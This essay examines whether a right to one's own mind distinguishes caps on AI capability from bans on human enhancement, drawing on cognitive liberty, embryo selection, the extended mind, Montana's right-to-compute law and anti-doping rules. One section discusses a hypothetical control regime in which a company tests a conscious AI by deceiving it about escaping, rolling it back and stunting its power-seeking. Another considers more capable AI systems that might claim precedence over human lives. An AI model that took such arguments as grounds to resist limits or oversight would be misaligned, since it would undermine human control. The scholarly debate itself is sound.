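Many people would justify treating AI and human enhancement differently by saying that a person has a right to their own mind and an AI system doesn't. On this view, a government may wrong someone by keeping them from becoming cleverer, but it wrongs nobody by keeping a model from becoming more capable. The parity argument could therefore fail even if an enhanced person and an AI system would be equally dangerous. But any right belongs to a particular holder and protects against particular acts, so an adult who wants an implant, parents who want to choose an embryo and a student who thinks with the help of AI would each have to appeal to a different right. Some philosophers also think an AI system could have rights.

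### The adult who wants to change their own mind

Bodily integrity is the right not to have others interfere with one's body without consent. It explains why a state may not force an implant on anyone, but it is a weaker argument against banning implants, because a ban leaves everyone's body as it was.

Mental integrity, the corresponding right for the mind, has a similar limitation. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) compares three accounts of what this right covers in human rights law: the Mental Control View, the Direct Harmful Interference View and the Significant Mental Interference View. Ligthart favours the last, and considers how direct and how harmful an interference is relevant to whether a state can justify it. A ban on memory implants doesn't seem to interfere with anyone's mental processes, so an account based on interference gives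 little help to someone who wants an implant. An account based on control might help more, since the ban takes away a choice about one's own mind.

Cognitive liberty is more useful to people who want to use enhancement. Erler and Müller follow Bublitz in defining it as freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes, but Bublitz also includes the freedom to change one's own mind by whatever means one chooses. A ban on enhancement directly restricts this second freedom.

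The protective side of cognitive liberty can count against enhancement. Some Chinese schools have tried out a headband, made by BrainCo, meant to measure how well pupils concentrate, and an employer could require staff to wear something similar. Erler and Müller ask whether people have a right to let their minds wander at work. If they do, pressure to improve their attention could violate cognitive liberty even if the device worked perfectly. Istace and Van Assche's *Neurotechnological cognitive enhancement and human rights* (2026) describes the relationship between the two as "a complex dynamic between empowerment and constraint".

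It's unclear how far existing law protects the freedom to enhance oneself. A Council of Europe (2025) report lists cognitive liberty and freedom of thought among the rights that neurotechnology affects. All the major human rights treaties protect freedom of thought, as Istace notes in *Stay out of my brain* (University of Antwerp). But those treaties were drafted to protect what people think, and it's a further step to say that they also protect a wish to think faster.

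A freedom to enhance one's own cognition could rest on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private life, which already protects self-determination and personal development. In *The Positive Dimension*, Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) ask whether Article 8 supports a right of convicted offenders to be offered treatments that act on the brain. Someone who wants an enhancement asks for less, only that the state not interfere. But this right to self-determination covers only choices that don't violate other people's rights or otherwise harm them. It therefore protects a student who takes modafinil at some risk to their own sleep much better than it would protect someone whose new abilities endangered millions.

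The right to cognitive liberty also applies most clearly to the weaker methods. Adults can decide for themselves whether to take modafinil, but its effects are small. The methods that might one day produce strong enhancement mostly work on embryos, so the person whose mind is changed doesn't make the decision. If a safe treatment could make willing adults as able as the best living scientists, their cognitive liberty would be a strong reason against a ban, and no company could claim the same right on behalf of a model. Until such a treatment exists, the right mostly counts against bans that few people have much reason to want.

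### Parents and the child they choose

Parents who want to select an embryo for intelligence can appeal to reproductive choice, the freedom to decide whether, when and how to have children. This freedom is strongest against a state that would force people to have children or prevent them from having any, and weaker as a claim to choose what a child will be like. British law, for example, lets parents use embryo testing to avoid a serious disease but forbids them to choose a child's sex for non-medical reasons, and few people regard that ban as a serious attack on the family.

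The child's interests may also limit what parents can do. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Some rights, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, belong to adults, but parents can violate them in advance by leaving the future adult nothing to choose between. One of his examples was Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school at about 14. The children's schooling prepared them for life on an Amish farm but for little else.

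General intelligence seems to open more careers than it closes, so a child's right to an open future is a poor reason to forbid parents to select for intelligence. It is a better objection to parents who choose a narrow gift, such as a talent for chess, and then plan the whole childhood around it. The right can't be a right to as many options as possible, because parents would then violate it whenever they declined to pay for piano lessons. So a supporter of enhancement can't use it to oppose a ban merely because the ban closes off futures that a cleverer child would have had.

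Selection and editing affect the child differently. Suppose a couple has five embryos and wants to transfer the one with the highest predicted IQ. If the law makes them choose at random, a different child will probably be born. Whichever child is born can't complain about having a few IQ points more or fewer, because the alternative for that child was not to exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If scientists edit an embryo, however, it's natural to say that the same child would have existed without the edit. An edit with a harmful side effect can therefore wrong the child in a way that selection usually can't.

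| Method | Right over one's own mind | Parents' reproductive choice | Child's right to an open future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or implant for a consenting adult | Supports access | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Drug or implant for a child | The child can't yet consent | Doesn't apply, though parents have some authority over treatment | Limits what parents may choose |
| Embryo selection | Doesn't apply | Supports access, but less strongly than for the choice to have a child | Applies mainly to how parents raise the child |
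| Germline editing | Doesn't apply | Supports access, but the risk to the child weakens it | Counts against edits that narrow the child's options |

Cherry and Fan (2026) note in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* that some supporters also appeal to fairness, arguing that enhancement may be morally required because nature distributes abilities unequally. On this argument, someone born with a poor memory would have a stronger claim to enhancement than someone who merely wants to get further ahead. The argument supports raising the lowest abilities but gives little reason to make an average person exceptional.

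A company that wants to train a model has no freedom comparable to reproductive choice. Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that creating and raising children is an important part of a worthwhile life for humans, whereas a company has no welfare that a new mind could improve. So a ban on embryo selection restricts a choice that matters to parents in a way that training a model doesn't matter to a company. The difference is real but smaller than the slogan about a right to one's own mind suggests, because the parents are making a choice about someone else's mind.

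### Emma and wrongful stunting

The slogan also assumes that AI systems have no rights. Bradley and Saad argue that if an AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, the usual ways of making it safe could seriously wrong it.

Their main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation of a human brain. In their story, AI disasters in the 2030s lead governments to ban any model more advanced than GPT-7. By 2080 researchers have turned to brain emulation, which the ban doesn't cover. A company called OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and builds Emma from the results. The science of the time gives strong reasons to think she is conscious. To make her safe, OpenMind tricks her into believing that she has escaped, watches what she does, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she chooses badly. After she becomes coherent, she goes through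 about ten million years of subjective time before her first limited release. Her copies then go through about ten billion more.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind wrongs Emma, including deception, confinement and the destruction of her copies. The one closest to a capability cap is "wrongful stunting". OpenMind lets Emma's abilities grow only in small steps and reverses any larger gain. It also impairs her ability to seek power and limits her general capacity to improve herself or change her values. It improves her memory and speed, but only because that makes her more useful. Bradley and Saad conclude that OpenMind has to justify this treatment, since it would be wrong to treat a human the same way.

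As a compromise, OpenMind could stunt only Emma's dangerous abilities, enhance others in compensation, and let her develop freely once it had finished aligning her. Bradley and Saad reject both the compensation and the delay. Stunting violates a person's autonomy, and a company that picks which of her abilities to improve is still choosing for her. Letting her develop an ability later doesn't undo the wrong of stopping her earlier. They also think lifting every limit would be risky even after alignment, and that a sensible company would keep some in case her values later changed.

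Giving Emma a lot of pleasure wouldn't solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having supported a colleague's large pay rise doesn't entitle him to steal $1,000 from her. Compensation also can't pass from one life to another, so if OpenMind deletes an early copy of Emma and treats a later one generously, the early copy has received nothing.

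The reply about delay seems too strong. A chemistry teacher who won't show 13-year-olds how to make explosives is delaying an ability for other people's safety, and hardly anyone would say this wrongs the pupils. They lose very little, and the danger is real. But parents who kept a gifted daughter from learning to read until she was ten, so that her brothers wouldn't feel stupid, would wrong her seriously. Whether a delay is wrong probably depends on how much the person loses and what the delay prevents. If Emma could endanger everyone, delaying some of her abilities might be justified even though she has rights.

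Bradley and Saad's answer to this counts against creating Emma at all. They say that OpenMind can't plead self-defence for destroying her copies, because it created her knowing how dangerous she might be. The same reasoning applies to stunting, since a company that has to cripple someone's abilities to keep other people safe should have considered that before creating her.

Emma is an easy case, since she is modelled on the human brain and experts believe she is conscious. Bradley and Saad's example of today's kind of AI is Antony, an imagined model from 2030 that matches humans on nearly all cognitive tasks and has many of the features that leading theories associate with consciousness. They don't claim to know that Antony is conscious. They cite a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting that some future AI systems would be conscious, while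 22% rejected or leaned towards rejecting this.

They argue that even a small chance that Emma's interests are comparable to a human's matters. If that chance is 1%, her copies' ten billion years of testing amount in expectation to 100 million years in the life of such a being, or more than a million human lifetimes. The same calculation is much less reliable for Antony, because nobody knows what chance to assign or how many years of experience a model has while it answers a million people at once.

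### Preventing a mind and stunting one

Even if AI systems have a right not to be stunted, most proposed caps wouldn't violate it. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind's rollbacks stunt Emma, who already exists and loses something, but the governments' ban on models beyond GPT-7 doesn't stunt those models, because nobody has built them. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating AI systems that might have moral status until the ethical problems are resolved. They can consistently ask for this because delaying Emma's creation wouldn't delay Emma's development.

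The couple with five embryos are in a similar position. If the law forbids them to use a score for intelligence, the embryo with the highest score may stay in the freezer, but no adult becomes less intelligent as a result. Someone who thinks that embryos are already persons will object to leaving it there. Selecting for intelligence also leaves four embryos in the freezer, though, so this objection gives no reason to favour the one with the highest score.

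So whether a cap could stunt anyone depends largely on when it takes effect.

| Limit on AI | Closest human case | Whether it stunts anyone |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on training a new, more capable model | A ban on selecting embryos for intelligence | No, since the more capable mind never exists |
| A ban on training an existing model further | A ban on enhancing someone who already exists | Possibly, if the model has moral status and would still be the same individual afterwards |
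| Removing an ability that a model already has | A drug that damages someone's memory | Yes, if the model has moral status |
| A ban on releasing or using a model | Keeping a person locked up or out of work | No, though it might wrong the model by confining it |

The ban on further training is the hardest of these to judge, because developers sometimes train a new model from the saved state of an old one, and there is no agreed test for whether the result is the same individual or a new one. If it is the same individual, the ban resembles a ban on editing an embryo, since that individual would otherwise have become more capable. If it is a new individual, the ban resembles a ban on embryo selection.

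Stunting also implies a level that the being should have reached. Children who get too little iodine in early life grow up less intelligent than they would have been, so a government that banned iodised salt would stunt them. Doctors know roughly what healthy development looks like, and Emma's human architecture gives her a similar standard. An ordinary AI model has no such standard, so refusing to train it further may be more like refusing to pay for a graduate's third degree. The charge would be more convincing against a company that blocked a model's own plans for what to learn, because Bradley and Saad's complaint is about autonomy.

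A ban on training more capable AI systems is like a ban on embryo selection in that neither leaves a mind with a complaint. Anyone who takes the interests of AI systems seriously therefore has reason to prefer such a ban to creating the systems and holding them back. Adults who seek enhancement do have a complaint if it is banned, so a parity argument about them is much harder to make than one about embryos.

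### AI as part of the user's mind

A cap on AI could also restrict people who use AI. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. A DeepMind employee placed the stones where AlphaGo recommended. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm asks whether the employee had in effect acquired the ability to beat Lee Sedol, and so whether he was an enhanced human being.

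Nyholm makes the question harder by imagining that the man hardly knows the rules and hears AlphaGo's moves through a hidden earpiece. Lee Sedol would think he was facing a player of extraordinary talent. If the earpiece counts as part of the man's mind, then in a sense Lee would be right. A ban on AlphaGo would then restrict what the man's mind could do, as a ban on implants would.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed the theory of the extended mind, set conditions for counting an object such as Otto's notebook as part of a person's mind. As Nyholm explains, the object must be a constant and reliable part of the person's life, its information must be easy to access, and the person must accept that information automatically. AlphaGo might have met the last two conditions for the man at the Go board for an afternoon, but it was hardly a constant part of his life.

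A phone assistant could meet all three. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who carries an AI moral adviser everywhere and always accepts its advice without hesitation. Under the theory of the extended mind, one could say that Theodore reasons about ethics when the adviser does. Erler and Müller consider this a weak defence of relying on such an adviser because the theory is so controversial. They also think that someone who could only repeat the device's reasons would have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

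Theodore's case shows an odd result of the condition about automatic acceptance. A scientist who checks everything a model tells her doesn't meet the condition, so the model isn't part of her mind, while someone who believes whatever the model writes does meet it. A right based on this theory would therefore give the most protection to the people who use AI least carefully.

Caps on frontier models raise a further problem for the theory, because they apply to the systems that work most independently. The philosopher Karina Vold argues that the more independently an AI system works, the less sense it makes to treat it as an extension of someone's mind. Chalmers has suggested that even ChatGPT may work too independently to qualify. An agent that spends a day writing software while its user sleeps looks much more like an employee than a notebook.

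Nyholm's alternative description is that the man at the board has become artificially intelligent, meaning that he behaves as if he had great natural ability, without having it. One test is whether he deserves praise for winning, and Nyholm thinks he doesn't, since he showed no special talent or effort. This test isn't decisive, because someone whose parents edited their genome did nothing to earn their talent either, though that person would at least understand the moves.

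If an AI assistant did count as part of its user's mind, the right to mental integrity would cover much more, as Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, and might protect some devices as parts of the person. A government that deleted Theodore's adviser would be interfering with his mind, and so would the company that made the adviser, whenever it replaced an old model with a new one. AI companies replace models so often that, on this view, they would already be violating the right on an enormous scale. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd can agree with Heinrichs that things outside the head usually deserve less protection, especially when they are easy to replace.

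Mental integrity would protect at most the assistant Theodore already had, which a cap on future models would not affect. To object to the cap, he would have to appeal to the other half of cognitive liberty, the freedom to improve his mind by means he chooses. If that freedom includes a better implant, it's hard to see why it should exclude a better assistant that is just as much a part of him. The parity is close for AI of this kind, and in both cases the freedom ends where it seriously endangers others.

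Most uses of AI are not like this, but capping them still means forgoing benefits. A patient whose doctor would have made a better diagnosis with a stronger model loses something important, even though nobody has interfered with the doctor's mind. That loss may be very large, but it doesn't have the special weight of a right over one's own thoughts.

### The right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is meant to protect users by limiting the government's power to restrict the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes. Any restriction that infringes on citizens' fundamental rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines computational resources broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

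Montana's act bases the right to compute on property and freedom of expression, both of which the state constitution protects, and doesn't mention a right to one's mind. The Montana Code Annotated places *Right to compute* (2025) in a chapter on state actions that affect private property. This basis is much less controversial than the extended mind, since nobody has to show that a computer is part of its owner. But it also gives the owner a weaker claim, because governments tax, license and confiscate property for reasons that would never justify doing anything similar to a brain.

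The act wouldn't prevent a national or international cap, because it binds only the state and its local governments and leaves federal law untouched. Even within Montana, a cap could survive if it served a compelling interest, meaning one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means can't achieve. Preventing mass deaths would surely qualify, but the right's main effect is to put the burden on the government to show that the cap is necessary and that alternatives such as safety tests wouldn't be enough.

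Montana legislators also weakened a safety rule in the bill. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, an earlier version dealt with shutting down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, while the final one requires only a risk management policy. MultiState also describes a narrower Arizona law that stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home.

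Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* lists New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota among other states that have considered similar bills. New Hampshire's House passed its bill in March 2026. The advocacy group ALEC Action, in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, hoped the state would become the second, after Montana, to recognise the right. But the Senate sent the bill for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

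The compute caps under discussion would barely affect the private citizens invoked in these laws. A home computer that performed 100 trillion operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The cap would restrict companies with large data centres, and would affect individuals only through the models they could no longer buy. A ban on an enhancement drug, by contrast, directly restricts the people who want to take it.

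### Whether more capable minds could permissibly sacrifice us

Some philosophers worry that enhancement could weaken the rights of people who do not want to be enhanced. Most people think that scientists may kill mice to develop a medicine but may not kill a person for the same purpose, because a person has a higher moral status. If enhanced beings had a moral status as far above ours as ours is above that of mice, perhaps it would be permissible to sacrifice us for their sake. They would not have to be cruel to do so, since even beings with perfect morals might conclude that it was allowed.

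Ordinary differences in intelligence don't change moral status. Nobody thinks doctors may take the organs of someone with an IQ of 100 to save someone with an IQ of 150. So strong enhancement gives no reason to expect a higher status, because some people already have that much ability. The worry has to be about changes far beyond the human range. *Weak transhumanism* suggests that any enhancement that leads to a serious debate about moral status is probably radical.

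Allen Buchanan doubts that even radical enhancement could raise anyone's moral status above that of a person. One argument for this view treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act, and answer to others for it, has full moral status, and being better at it adds nothing, just as a perfect driving test earns the same licence as a bare pass. But a mouse that could think about status might also have supposed that none was higher than its own, and we have an obvious motive for believing that there is no threshold above the one we have crossed.

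Buchanan also questions whether beings of higher moral status would make ordinary people worse off. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, thinks this response fails. He responds instead that ordinary people might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm, but the overall distribution of this immunity need not get worse.

Suppose ten people are on a sinking ship and the lifeboat has room for five. If they draw lots, each has a one in two chance of surviving. Now suppose five of them are enhanced and get the places because enhancement gives them higher status. The enhanced are certain to live and the others to drown. The average chance is still one in two, since the enhanced have gained exactly what the others have lost. Many people will think this distribution is worse because it's unequal, but the inequality isn't inevitable, since all ten would go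 back to drawing lots if they were all enhanced.

The case looks different if the higher status belongs to AI systems. If five of them are on board and take the five places, all ten humans drown. Enhancement can benefit some of the original passengers, but here only newcomers benefit. Someone who counts every being's immunity impartially may not care who the newcomers are. People who accept some partiality for humanity will care a lot, and they could object similarly to a separate population of genetically engineered children.

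The philosopher Nicholas Agar agrees that enhancement could create "post-persons" with a higher status, and argues that creating them would be wrong. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons might be possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. For example, post-persons who cured cancer might save far more ordinary people than they sacrificed. That could outweigh the harm, but it wouldn't compensate the people they sacrificed, just as kindness to a later copy of Emma doesn't compensate an earlier one.

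Ordinary people could lose out even if no being can have higher moral status than they do. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas 2012) discusses a model from the philosopher David DeGrazia in which all sentient beings have the same status, but some are owed more because their interests are stronger or more numerous. On this view, we should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose. A being that could expect a thousand years of rich experience would then have a stronger claim to be saved than any of us. If an AI system had interests like that, a company could make a million copies, and their combined claims might outweigh those of a city's residents.

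This worry therefore applies to AI as well as to enhancement, and copying could make it more serious for AI. But it applies only to AI systems with moral status. A model with no experiences or interests of its own might kill people, but it could never have a claim that made killing them permissible. An enhanced person, by contrast, would certainly have at least the moral status of a person.

Ordinary people can prevent the creation of beings whose needs would take precedence over everyone else's without wronging anyone, as long as they act before any such beings exist. Nobody has a duty to create them, and beings who never exist don't miss their privileges. If anyone learns how to tell whether an AI system has experiences or interests, it may also be possible to build very capable systems that have neither, and so have no claim to precedence. Parents could not ethically do the same with a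 child.

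## What doping rules justify, and whether it carries over

Athletics officials first banned stimulants in 1928. Sport now has the most developed system for restricting human enhancement, with an international code, accredited laboratories and a court of appeal. People who want to limit cognitive enhancement or AI could treat it as a precedent. Its value as a precedent depends on the reasons for the rules and whether those reasons apply outside a contest.

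### How officials decide what to ban

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its test for banning a substance or method is the same as in the version it replaces. The agency considers something for its Prohibited List if it meets any two of three criteria:

1. It improves sporting performance, or could do so.
2. It is an actual or potential risk to the athlete's health.
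3. Its use violates the spirit of sport, which includes "the dedicated perfection of each Athlete's natural talents".

The agency also bans substances that could hide the use of others. Athletes can't challenge its decision to put something on the list.

Since a drug has to meet only two of the three criteria, the agency can ban one that doesn't improve performance if it is dangerous and contrary to the spirit of sport. *Performance enhancement, elite athletes and anti doping governance* describes considerable support for making enhancement a necessary condition for a ban in the 2015 version of the Code, at a time when the evidence behind the list was often poor. The agency still uses the two-out-of-three test.

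Improving performance isn't sufficient for a ban either. Savulescu and Foddy, in *Why We Should Allow Performance Enhancement in Sport*, point out that caffeine is legal although it can help an athlete last up to 20% longer before exhaustion. Athletes may also sleep in a tent with thin air, which makes the body produce more of the hormone EPO and so more red blood cells. Injecting EPO also increases red blood cells, but the agency bans it. Savulescu and Foddy call this inconsistent.

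The agency could defend the difference by appealing to the spirit of sport. In a debate published by Nautilus, Sparrow argues that spectators want to see the limits of the human body and have a fairly clear sense that using some drugs doesn't involve the virtues they are looking for. That may be a good enough reason for a rule in a game, where people can choose what they want to test, but it would be a weak reason for a law limiting how intelligent people may become.

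Athletes who need a banned drug for a medical condition can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. The treatment may restore normal health but shouldn't improve performance beyond that, so officials have to draw the same disputed line between therapy and enhancement that a general law would need. *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton, 2004) gives the example of Kevin Hall, an American sailor who lost his testicles to cancer and needed testosterone injections to stay healthy. He had to prove to four governing bodies that he wasn't seeking an advantage.

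The Code also imposes strict liability, which means that testers who find a banned substance in an athlete's sample don't have to show that the athlete took it deliberately or carelessly. Someone who swallows a contaminated vitamin pill has still broken the rules, although a lack of fault can reduce or remove the ban. Strict liability of this kind would be very harsh as criminal law, but it is easier to defend as a condition for entering a race.

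### No ceiling on natural ability

Doping rules restrict the means athletes use to improve without limiting how well they may perform. An athlete who takes a banned drug commits an offence even if they finish last, because the World Anti-Doping Code makes it irrelevant whether the drug worked. An enormous natural advantage breaks no doping rule. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won Olympic gold in 1964, had a genetic mutation that gave him 40 to 50% more red blood cells than average. Some sports have restricted natural testosterone in women's events, but those rules determine who may enter a category and don't limit how fast anyone may run.

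Doping rules restrict how athletes improve their performance, whereas a capability cap limits what an AI system can do, however its developers achieved it. The equivalent in athletics would be a rule that nobody may run 100 metres in under 9.8 seconds. If governments copied doping rules for AI, they would ban particular training methods and let developers make models as capable as they could by other means. A compute threshold is a mixed case because it limits an input in order to limit capability.

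Cycling once had a rule that looked more like a cap. Its governing body stopped riders from racing if their haematocrit, the share of their blood made up of red cells, was above 50%. About 5% of people exceed that level naturally. Riders could still race if medical tests showed that their high value was natural, so even this limit depended on how a rider had come to exceed it. Savulescu and colleagues mention Charles Wegelius, a British rider who was banned and then cleared in 2003. Surgeons had removed his spleen, an organ that clears red cells from the blood, after an accident.

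Equipment rules also restrict means. Nearly all the swimming medallists at the 2008 Olympics wore the LZR Racer, a full-body suit that reduced drag and made swimmers more buoyant. So did 23 of the 25 swimmers who broke world records, according to The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans*. Swimming's governing body later banned the suit, without limiting how fast athletes could swim, on the principle that the sport is "essentially based on the physical performance of the athlete".

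### Allowing drugs within safe limits

Savulescu and colleagues would drop most of this. They propose that officials stop looking for EPO and instead measure each athlete's haematocrit, excluding anyone above a safe level whether the cause is a drug, training or a mutation. One study they cite found that men with a haematocrit of 51% or more had 2.5 times the usual risk of stroke. Their proposal would still ban drugs that are harmful in themselves, such as anabolic steroids.

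Savulescu and colleagues rest part of their case on a parity argument. They argue that if officials let someone with a natural haematocrit of 60% compete, they must consider the risk reasonable, so they should let everyone else reach 60% too. They also think this would make sport fairer, because EPO costs less than equipment that simulates altitude. At 2004 prices, EPO cost about $122 a month, while a thin-air machine with a tent cost about $7,000, enough to buy EPO for almost five years.

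The proposal would replace a limit on the methods athletes use with a limit on a bodily measurement, which makes it the closest thing in sport to a capability cap. A 50% limit would probably have excluded Mäntyranta. But the limit is meant to prevent strokes, and it would not restrict how fast an athlete who stayed below it could be. A government that took the same approach to AI would let developers use any training method as long as the model passed tests for dangerous abilities.

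Bans can also make athletes less safe. Kayser, Mauron and Miah (2007), in *Current anti-doping policy*, report that after testers learned to detect an injected steroid with few side effects, athletes switched to pills that had more side effects but left the body sooner. Kayser and colleagues argue that medical supervision might reveal which drugs are really dangerous.

### What happened at the Enhanced Games

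The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, were the first big test of open doping. Athletes competed in swimming, weightlifting and sprinting for $250,000 per win and $1 million for beating a world record. Farrant (2026) reports in *Inside the Enhanced Games* that among the athletes who doped, 91% used testosterone, 79% human growth hormone, 62% stimulants such as Adderall and 41% EPO.

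Only one athlete, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a world record. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds (about 0.3%) faster than the official record, while wearing a banned suit. Three winners said they had taken no drugs. One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, slower than the 9.81 he ran at the 2024 Olympics.

These results don't show that the drugs failed. Hu, Papamichalopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *After the enhanced games*, point out that the event wasn't a controlled experiment, and that technique, training and equipment also affect performance. ASCEND 001, a study of some of the athletes, has begun a five-year follow-up, but even that may not show what any single drug did.

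The Games are better evidence about rules. As Hu and colleagues argue, officials who permit enhancement still have to decide which drugs and doses to allow, who is healthy enough to take them, and how to check that athletes comply. In *Watching risk*, Demas (2026) adds that the organisers often didn't disclose which substances a particular athlete had used, which undermines the claim that open doping is transparent. Demas also doubts that open doping makes sport fairer, because richer athletes can get better drugs and doctors.

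Demas also worries about the pressure on athletes who would rather not risk their health. Savulescu and Foddy reply that offering athletes a safe drug is no more coercive than offering them prize money. This is a good reply if the drug is safe, but the athletes in Las Vegas combined several drugs, and nobody yet knows the long-term effects.

### The doping dilemma and the AI race

Suppose two equally good cyclists compete for a prize worth 100 to each. If both ride clean, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. A drug would raise a rider's chance to 90% against a clean rival, but would do harm worth 20 to the rider's health. If both take it, their chances are even again. The table shows a rider's expected payoff in each case.

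| | Your rival rides clean | Your rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| You ride clean | 50 | 10 |
| You dope | 70 | 30 |

As with the ten job applicants, each rider does better by doping, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both dope than if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) note that theorists have often modelled doping this way since the early 1990s. Both riders have a reason to want a ban, as long as testing is good enough to deter cheats.

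The dilemma depends on the drug harming the riders' health. If the drug were free and harmless, the riders would get 50 each whether both took it or neither did. So the dilemma supports banning dangerous drugs, which Savulescu and colleagues would ban anyway, but it gives the riders no reason to want a ban on safe ones.

The argument that a doping ban spares athletes a mutually harmful race may also support limits that few people want. In *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, Haugen (2023) argues that training has the same structure as doping. Each athlete gains by training harder than the others, but if they all do it, they are all more tired and no likelier to win. Hardly anyone concludes that officials should limit training hours. Anyone who would ban drugs but not hard training therefore needs a further reason, such as the view that sport should reward effort.

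Two AI companies could face a similar choice between finishing their safety tests and releasing a model early. Whichever releases early may take customers from the other, so both may do it even if both would prefer to wait. A company can therefore call for a law to slow the whole industry while refusing to slow down alone, without contradicting itself.

But a cyclist who dopes mainly damages their own health, whereas a dangerous model can harm everyone. Suppose the companies compete for the same prize of 100, with the same chances, and each one that hurries creates a risk that lowers both companies' payoffs by 30. If only one hurries, it gets 60 and its careful rival gets −20. If both hurry, they get −10 each, much worse than the 30 that the doped cyclists get. Each company still does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. This makes the case for a binding rule stronger than in cycling,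 even before counting the harm to people outside the two companies.

Outsiders might also gain from the race, for example if it led to better medicines. Haugen finds that economic competition need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Whether governments should slow an AI race therefore depends mostly on how it affects outsiders, who aren't included in the cyclists' table.

### Chess and examinations

In chess, the parity between drugs and AI largely holds. The international chess federation, FIDE, applies the World Anti-Doping Code, so players may not take amphetamines or modafinil for a game without an exemption. FIDE's laws of chess also forbid players to get advice or consult an electronic device during a game. A chess program on a phone helps far more than any pill, since it can beat the world champion, but the objection to both is that the game is supposed to test the player's own skill.

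On the general account of this kind of unfairness in Douglas (2007), *Enhancement in Sport, and Enhancement outside Sport*, a contest's result is unfair if it depends partly on something irrelevant to what the contest should test. Douglas thinks most sports test both natural ability and effort, although some, such as Formula One, also test technology. On this account, a chess federation has no grounds to object to a separate tournament for computers, or to anyone building a stronger program.

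The parity is less exact when players prepare for a game. The anti-doping agency bans some drugs at all times because they could improve performance in later competitions. Chess players may study with a program for months and memorise its best moves, which also improves their later performance. FIDE can defend this by saying that players still have to learn the moves and remember them at the board. So a fair contest can let players learn from AI beforehand but forbid them to consult it during the game.

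Examinations are similar, although they usually have stricter rules about AI than about drugs. Candidates normally can't consult a model unless the examiners allow it. Rules against stimulants are less common, but Duke University decided in 2011 that using prescription drugs without authorisation to improve academic performance was cheating. An examiner who cares about fairness has some reason to forbid both, but a much stronger reason to forbid AI, because a model can write the whole answer, while stimulants have small effects on healthy people. Exemptions make sense for both. A candidate with an attention disorder may take prescribed medication, and a blind candidate may use software that reads the questions aloud.

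Fairness also depends on what the examiner wants to know. If an employer wants to find out how well applicants will program with AI help, a test without AI may measure the wrong thing. If the employer needs people who can spot a model's mistakes, testing applicants without one makes sense.

During China's college entrance exam in June 2025, companies including Alibaba and ByteDance switched off chatbot features that could answer questions from a photograph, even for people who weren't taking the exam. This cap on AI use for the sake of fairness was easy to justify because it covered a few features during exam hours. Fairness to the candidates would be a very poor reason to keep the features off all year.

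### Why fairness doesn't justify a general limit

Athletes accept anti-doping rules as a condition of taking part, and the Code distinguishes those rules from criminal and civil law. Professional athletes may have little choice, since refusing would end their careers. But they can leave the sport and still live under the same laws as everyone else. People who object to a national ban on cognitive enhancement can't opt out, because the ban applies to their whole lives. A cap on AI would also bind companies and users who never agreed to it. Governments can impose rules on people who don't consent, but they usually need a better reason than preserving a sport.

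The result of a race also matters mainly within the sport. If every sprinter became 2% faster, the same people would win the same medals. If two laboratories used AI to develop a malaria vaccine in three years instead of five, at most one of them might win a prize, but patients would get the vaccine two years sooner. Unlike the prize, the vaccine is not a positional good. The prize committee might have some reason to exclude work done by AI, but that wouldn't justify keeping the vaccine from patients.

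Douglas accepts that many people think income should depend on effort or merit. On those views, an enhanced banker's extra income might be undeserved. But Douglas argues that nobody can reasonably object to a change that makes one person richer and leaves nobody worse off, whereas in sport an irrelevant advantage is unfair even if it only changes the ranking. If enhancement or AI does make some workers worse off, a government can tax the gains to compensate those workers, but a sports federation can't give the runner-up a share of first place.

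Some of the reasons for doping rules do apply at work. If lorry drivers felt they had to take a dangerous stimulant to keep up with one another, they would be in the same dilemma as the cyclists, and a ban could protect them all. But that argument depends on the danger to their health, so it wouldn't justify banning a safe drug that kept them alert, which other road users would have a reason to welcome.

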